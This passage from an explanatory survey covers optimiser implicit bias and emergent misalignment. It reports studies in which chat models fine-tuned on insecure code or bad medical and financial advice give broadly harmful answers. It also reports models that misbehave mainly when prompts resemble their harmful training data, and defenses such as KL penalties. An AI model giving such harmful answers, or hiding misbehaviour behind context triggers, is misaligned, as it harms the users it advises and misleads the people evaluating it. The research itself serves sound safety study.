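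The walk visits rare combinations as often as common ones, so it can measure networks that random guessing would never find. Among the settings that fit every training image, the number of settings fell steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy. Guess and check would therefore almost always find one with about that accuracy. The researchers compared this value with the accuracy of gradient-based training, whose advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

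An argument that Pakman and colleagues trace to Berchenko and to Buzaglo and colleagues helps explain this. Suppose a random network has a one in a trillion chance of computing the correct function. Guess and check then needs, on average, at most about a trillion guesses. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 600 examples, a trillion candidates are unlikely to include one that fits them all but is wrong on more than 5% of inputs. With 16 examples, the same calculation only rules out error rates above about 85%, which is too weak to be useful.

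The argument requires the correct function to be fairly common among random networks, so Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of a bias towards simple functions. Their experiments use only binary weights and at most 600 images. A shrinking gap in accuracy also does not necessarily mean that the optimiser matters less in relative terms. If one method improves from 80% to 96% and the other from 60% to 92%, the gap falls from 20 points to 4, but the second method still makes twice as many errors.

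### Writing the optimiser's preference as a penalty

Guess and check can measure how much an optimiser contributes, but not which solutions it prefers. One way to investigate that is to treat the trained weights as the minimiser of L(w) + R(w), where R is an unknown penalty, and work out what R must have been. At such a minimum,

∇R(w) = −∇L(w)

For an interpolating solution under squared error, the right-hand side is zero. If the penalty is vanishingly small, however, ∇R(w) still has to be a combination of the gradients of the outputs on the training examples. In the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with training input (2, 1) and target 2, this means that ∇R(w) is a multiple of (2, 1). If R is assumed to have the form |w₁|^p + |w₂|^p, then for positive weights

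p = 1 + log 2 / log(w₁/w₂)

The table shows this formula applied to the earlier example in which each weight is a product of two factors and training starts at scale α and uses no penalty.

| Starting scale α | Final (w₁, w₂) | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.996, 0.007) | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | (0.965, 0.069) | 1.26 |
| 1 | (0.811, 0.379) | 1.91 |
| 10 | (0.800, 0.400) | 2.00 |

The estimates correctly show a shift from something close to an L1 penalty to an L2 penalty, but they depend on the assumed form of R. If α stays at 0.1 and the target changes from 2 to 0.02, training ends at about (0.0081, 0.0038), and the estimate of p rises from 1.26 to 1.91. The optimiser, architecture and starting weights are the same in both cases, so no single p describes the solutions they produce. An estimated penalty is convincing only if it also predicts the solutions for training data not used to estimate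 it.

The estimate also combines the optimiser's effect with that of everything else that shapes the solution. Gradient descent gives p = 2 when it trains w₁ and w₂ directly from zero, whatever the scale of the target, so the lower values in the table come from the combination of gradient descent, the product architecture and small initialisation. If training included weight decay, R would include its effect too. Razin and Cohen's matrix example shows that implicit regularisation does not always correspond to minimising a norm.

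Pascanu and colleagues give an example of how closely the optimiser and the architecture are connected. An existing method called power-propagation encourages sparsity by replacing each weight θ with a power of another parameter, such as φ|φ|. With very small steps, gradient descent on φ changes θ at the rate

dθ/dt = −4|θ| ∂L/∂θ

An optimiser that scaled each weight's step by 4|θ| would have the same effect without changing the network. Small weights would barely move, and a weight at exactly zero would never move. Pascanu and colleagues argue that a standard added penalty cannot reproduce this behaviour exactly.

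### How much belongs to the optimiser

Peleg and Hein's digit task gives the most direct estimate of how much the optimiser contributes. Guess and check scored 82.8% and SGD from a standard initialisation scored 96.3%, where chance is 50%. Guess and check therefore achieved about 71% of SGD's 46.3-point gain over chance without an optimiser, and SGD with its initialisation scale added the other 29%. These shares apply to one small network and 16 images. In very wide matrix factorisations, guess and check does no better than chance, so nearly all the generalisation has to come from the optimiser and its initialisation.

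When both networks are trained with ordinary optimisers, the architecture often matters more than the optimiser. On clean 3D shapes, switching architectures under Adam changed accuracy by up to 10.2 points, while switching from Adam to Muon added between 2.0 and 5.2. The optimiser's effect also depends on the architecture. On damaged images, SGD beat Adam by 3.4 points with ResNet-18 but lost to it by 4.9 with ViT-S.

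The optimiser can affect internal features much more than it affects accuracy. A ViT-S trained with Muon had 3.7 times the effective rank of one trained with Adam, but was only 1.7 points more accurate on damaged images. The clearest case is the task with seven input and output formats. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but only SGD found one shared solution, although the architecture allowed both kinds of solution.

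## Weight norm and broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts a trained language model to a new purpose by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has the same effect.

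A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could fit its training examples by giving bad advice only on medical questions, so the training data alone do not explain why it becomes broadly misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with the broad one. They found that the broad solution reaches a lower training loss with a smaller change to the weights, and they offer this as a reason why training finds it.

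### Training a model to misbehave only on medical questions

Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with 48 layers, on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. They used LoRA, a method that keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a low-rank addition to it:

W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the addition has rank at most r. The experiments used r = 1, r = 32, and a steering vector, which is a single trained vector added to the model's internal signal. All three versions changed only layer 24.

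After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other domains did not separate the two behaviours. The model was still broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. At a dilution of 1 to 12, the general misalignment disappeared, but the rate of bad medical advice also fell below 5%.

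What worked was a penalty on changed behaviour outside medicine. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The researchers minimised

L(w) + βK(w)

where L is the loss on the medical examples, K is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on advice in other domains, and β sets the strength. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The narrow solution is therefore within the model's reach.

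A penalty that is too weak can hide the broad solution without preventing it. Some models trained with weak penalties gave misaligned answers only after the researchers scaled up the added weights. This did not happen with stronger penalties, so the researchers used the models trained with those penalties for the comparison.

The penalty's effect also depends on which examples it is applied to. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed the KL divergence on the harmful training examples. In a model with 7 billion weights, this cut general misalignment from 19.75% to 1.58%, but it also cut misaligned answers to medical questions from 51.73% to 35.77%.

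### Loss at equal norm

To compare the solutions at equal norm, Soligo and colleagues multiplied the added weights by a range of factors and measured the medical training loss each time. The narrow solution usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the broad solution's. This held for the steering vector and for both LoRA ranks.

Part of the result follows from the design. The broad solution comes from minimising L alone and the narrow one from minimising L + βK, so if both runs reach their minimum, the narrow solution cannot have the lower L. The difference in norm is more informative because the design does not imply it. But scaling the weights tests only one direction for each solution, and another narrow solution might have done better at the same norm.

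The researchers also tested robustness by mixing random noise into the added weights:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here x is the original vector or matrix and y is noise perpendicular to it. If y has the same norm as x, this rotates x without changing its norm. At every noise level, the training loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the broad one.

Although the broad solution needed smaller weights, it changed the model's predictions about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, even on medical questions. A likely reason is that pre-training had already given the model a feature for harmful behaviour in general, which a small weight change can activate. If so, the norm of each solution depends on how the pre-trained model represents harmful behaviour, just as the minimum-norm solution of a linear model depends on the units of its inputs. This does not explain why pre-training produces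 such a feature.

### Removing the penalty

When Soligo and colleagues removed the KL penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model became broadly misaligned again. The weights' move to the broad solution is informative, although some movement was unsurprising because the penalty had been balancing whatever gradient the medical loss still had.

The earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on the input (2, 1) with target 2, helps show what caused this. Let x₁ stand for harmful advice of any kind and x₂ for harmful medical advice. The minimum-norm solution, (0.8, 0.4), also responds to the non-medical input (1, 0). A strong penalty on that response leads to (0, 2), which has more than twice the norm. If the penalty is then removed, gradient descent stays at (0, 2) even though a solution with a smaller norm exists, because the training loss is already zero. Weight decay would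 slowly move the weights back.

Three claims are easy to confuse here:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The broad solution has a lower loss at a given norm | Measured, for one model and bad medical advice |
| Training prefers the broad solution for that reason | Consistent with the return to it, but not isolated |
| Weight decay enforces the preference | Not tested |

The broad solution has a lower loss, a smaller norm and more robustness to noise, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the preference for it. For example, large or noisy steps can favour solutions that are less sensitive to small weight changes, whatever their norm. A better test would change the norm each solution needs without changing its loss or robustness.

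### Why weight decay is an unlikely cause

Fine-tuning runs of this kind are usually too short for weight decay to do much. Kaczér and colleagues trained on 5,400 examples in batches of 16, which is about 338 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.01. Over the whole run, decay shrinks the weights by less than

338 × 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00034

or 0.034%. The slow slide towards smaller weights needs this product to be close to 1, which would take about 3,000 times as much training.

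Weight decay also does not penalise exactly the quantity that Soligo and colleagues measured. In full fine-tuning, it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their pre-trained values. In LoRA, it pulls them towards the original model, but penalising the factors A and B acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on the weight change BA, as with other matrix products. *GPart* (2026), a paper on an alternative to LoRA, points out that this controls only an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of the change. The two norms are equal at rank 1, but at rank 32 the nuclear norm can be up to 5.7 times the Frobenius norm.

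Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, directly penalised the size of the change in weights. They fine-tuned all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code, adding the penalty λ‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ is the vector of pre-trained weights. If the broadly misaligned solution fits the data with the smallest change in weights, one might expect a stronger penalty to push the model towards it.

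The norm penalty did not create broad misalignment in this test. Without the penalty, 0.12% of answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.75%, 0.62% and 1.12% at the three penalty strengths. Drake and Eberstadt regard these rates as background level. The rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, so the strongest penalty stopped the model from learning the task at all. The test used only one random seed, and the model was not broadly misaligned to begin with, so the test cannot show whether a norm penalty would strengthen broad misalignment where it already occurs.

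The rank of the weight change had a larger effect. With LoRA on the same insecure code, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank change has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill separately, so training uses the existing misaligned behaviour instead. But this pattern did not appear in models with 7 or 14 billion weights. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice also produced about 22% misaligned answers, so high capacity does not always keep the behaviour narrow.

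### The cost of a condition that misfires

In public discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested an explanation for the broad solution's lower loss that does not depend on weight norm. A narrowly misaligned model has to give bad advice only when the question is medical. Whenever it fails to recognise a medical question, it assigns very little probability to the bad answer in the training data, and cross-entropy penalises this heavily.

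Suppose that a broad model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. A narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 when it recognises the question as medical, which it does 98% of the time, and 0.0001 otherwise. Its average loss is

0.98 × 0.105 + 0.02 × 9.21 = 0.29

The narrow model gives the training answers a higher average probability (0.88) but has the higher loss. With these numbers, it does worse whenever the condition misfires on more than about 1.3% of questions.

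Another participant objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The researchers had not looked at the losses on individual examples, which would help settle the question. If misfires cause the difference in loss, a few examples should account for most of it. The misfire explanation may also be compatible with the norm result, since a sharper condition would misfire less often but might need larger weights.

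Models fine-tuned on a mix of harmful and harmless examples can learn to misbehave mainly in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code data. Always misbehaving would have raised the loss on the harmless examples, and these models learned to misbehave mainly in contexts that resembled the harmful ones. The absence of misaligned answers to general questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless elsewhere.

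### Other learning schedules

If several solutions fit the data about equally well, changing the learning-rate schedule might lead to a less harmful one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different schedules. Some lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

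They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score. This difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but 1.5 to 4.1 points on their two largest sets, of 200 and 320 questions. The large differences were probably noise from the small number of questions. Runs with lower training loss generally had worse alignment scores.

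This fits the view that the broad solution is easier to find, but the test covered only one model and one dataset, with runs of about 300 steps. The researchers note that all the runs may have ended at the same minimum, and they did not compare weight norms. Training lasted far longer in the image classifiers where the learning rate changed the solution.

### Sensitivity to the data

Details of the data had larger effects. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on bad and good financial advice. They reproduced emergent misalignment, then found that about 40 examples of good advice removed most of it and that further training on bad advice did not bring it back. This apparent resistance came largely from a difference in length. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar,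 bad advice could misalign the model again.

The format of the examples also affects misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that presenting the same content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also found that answers were less harmful the further a test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal representation. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

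Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful examples of one task in one domain, such as tutoring in medicine. The harmful behaviour spread more to the same task in other domains than to other tasks in the same domain, so distance from the training data depends more on task than on topic. The KL penalty that Soligo and colleagues used covered advice in other domains, where bad medical advice should spread most easily. A model that misbehaved on every medical task but nowhere else would be narrow in a different sense and might have a different norm.

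There may also be more than one broad solution. Soligo and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge to the same internal direction for misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found similar directions for medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but not for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%. The norm advantage that Soligo and colleagues measured for bad medical advice may therefore not apply to insecure code.
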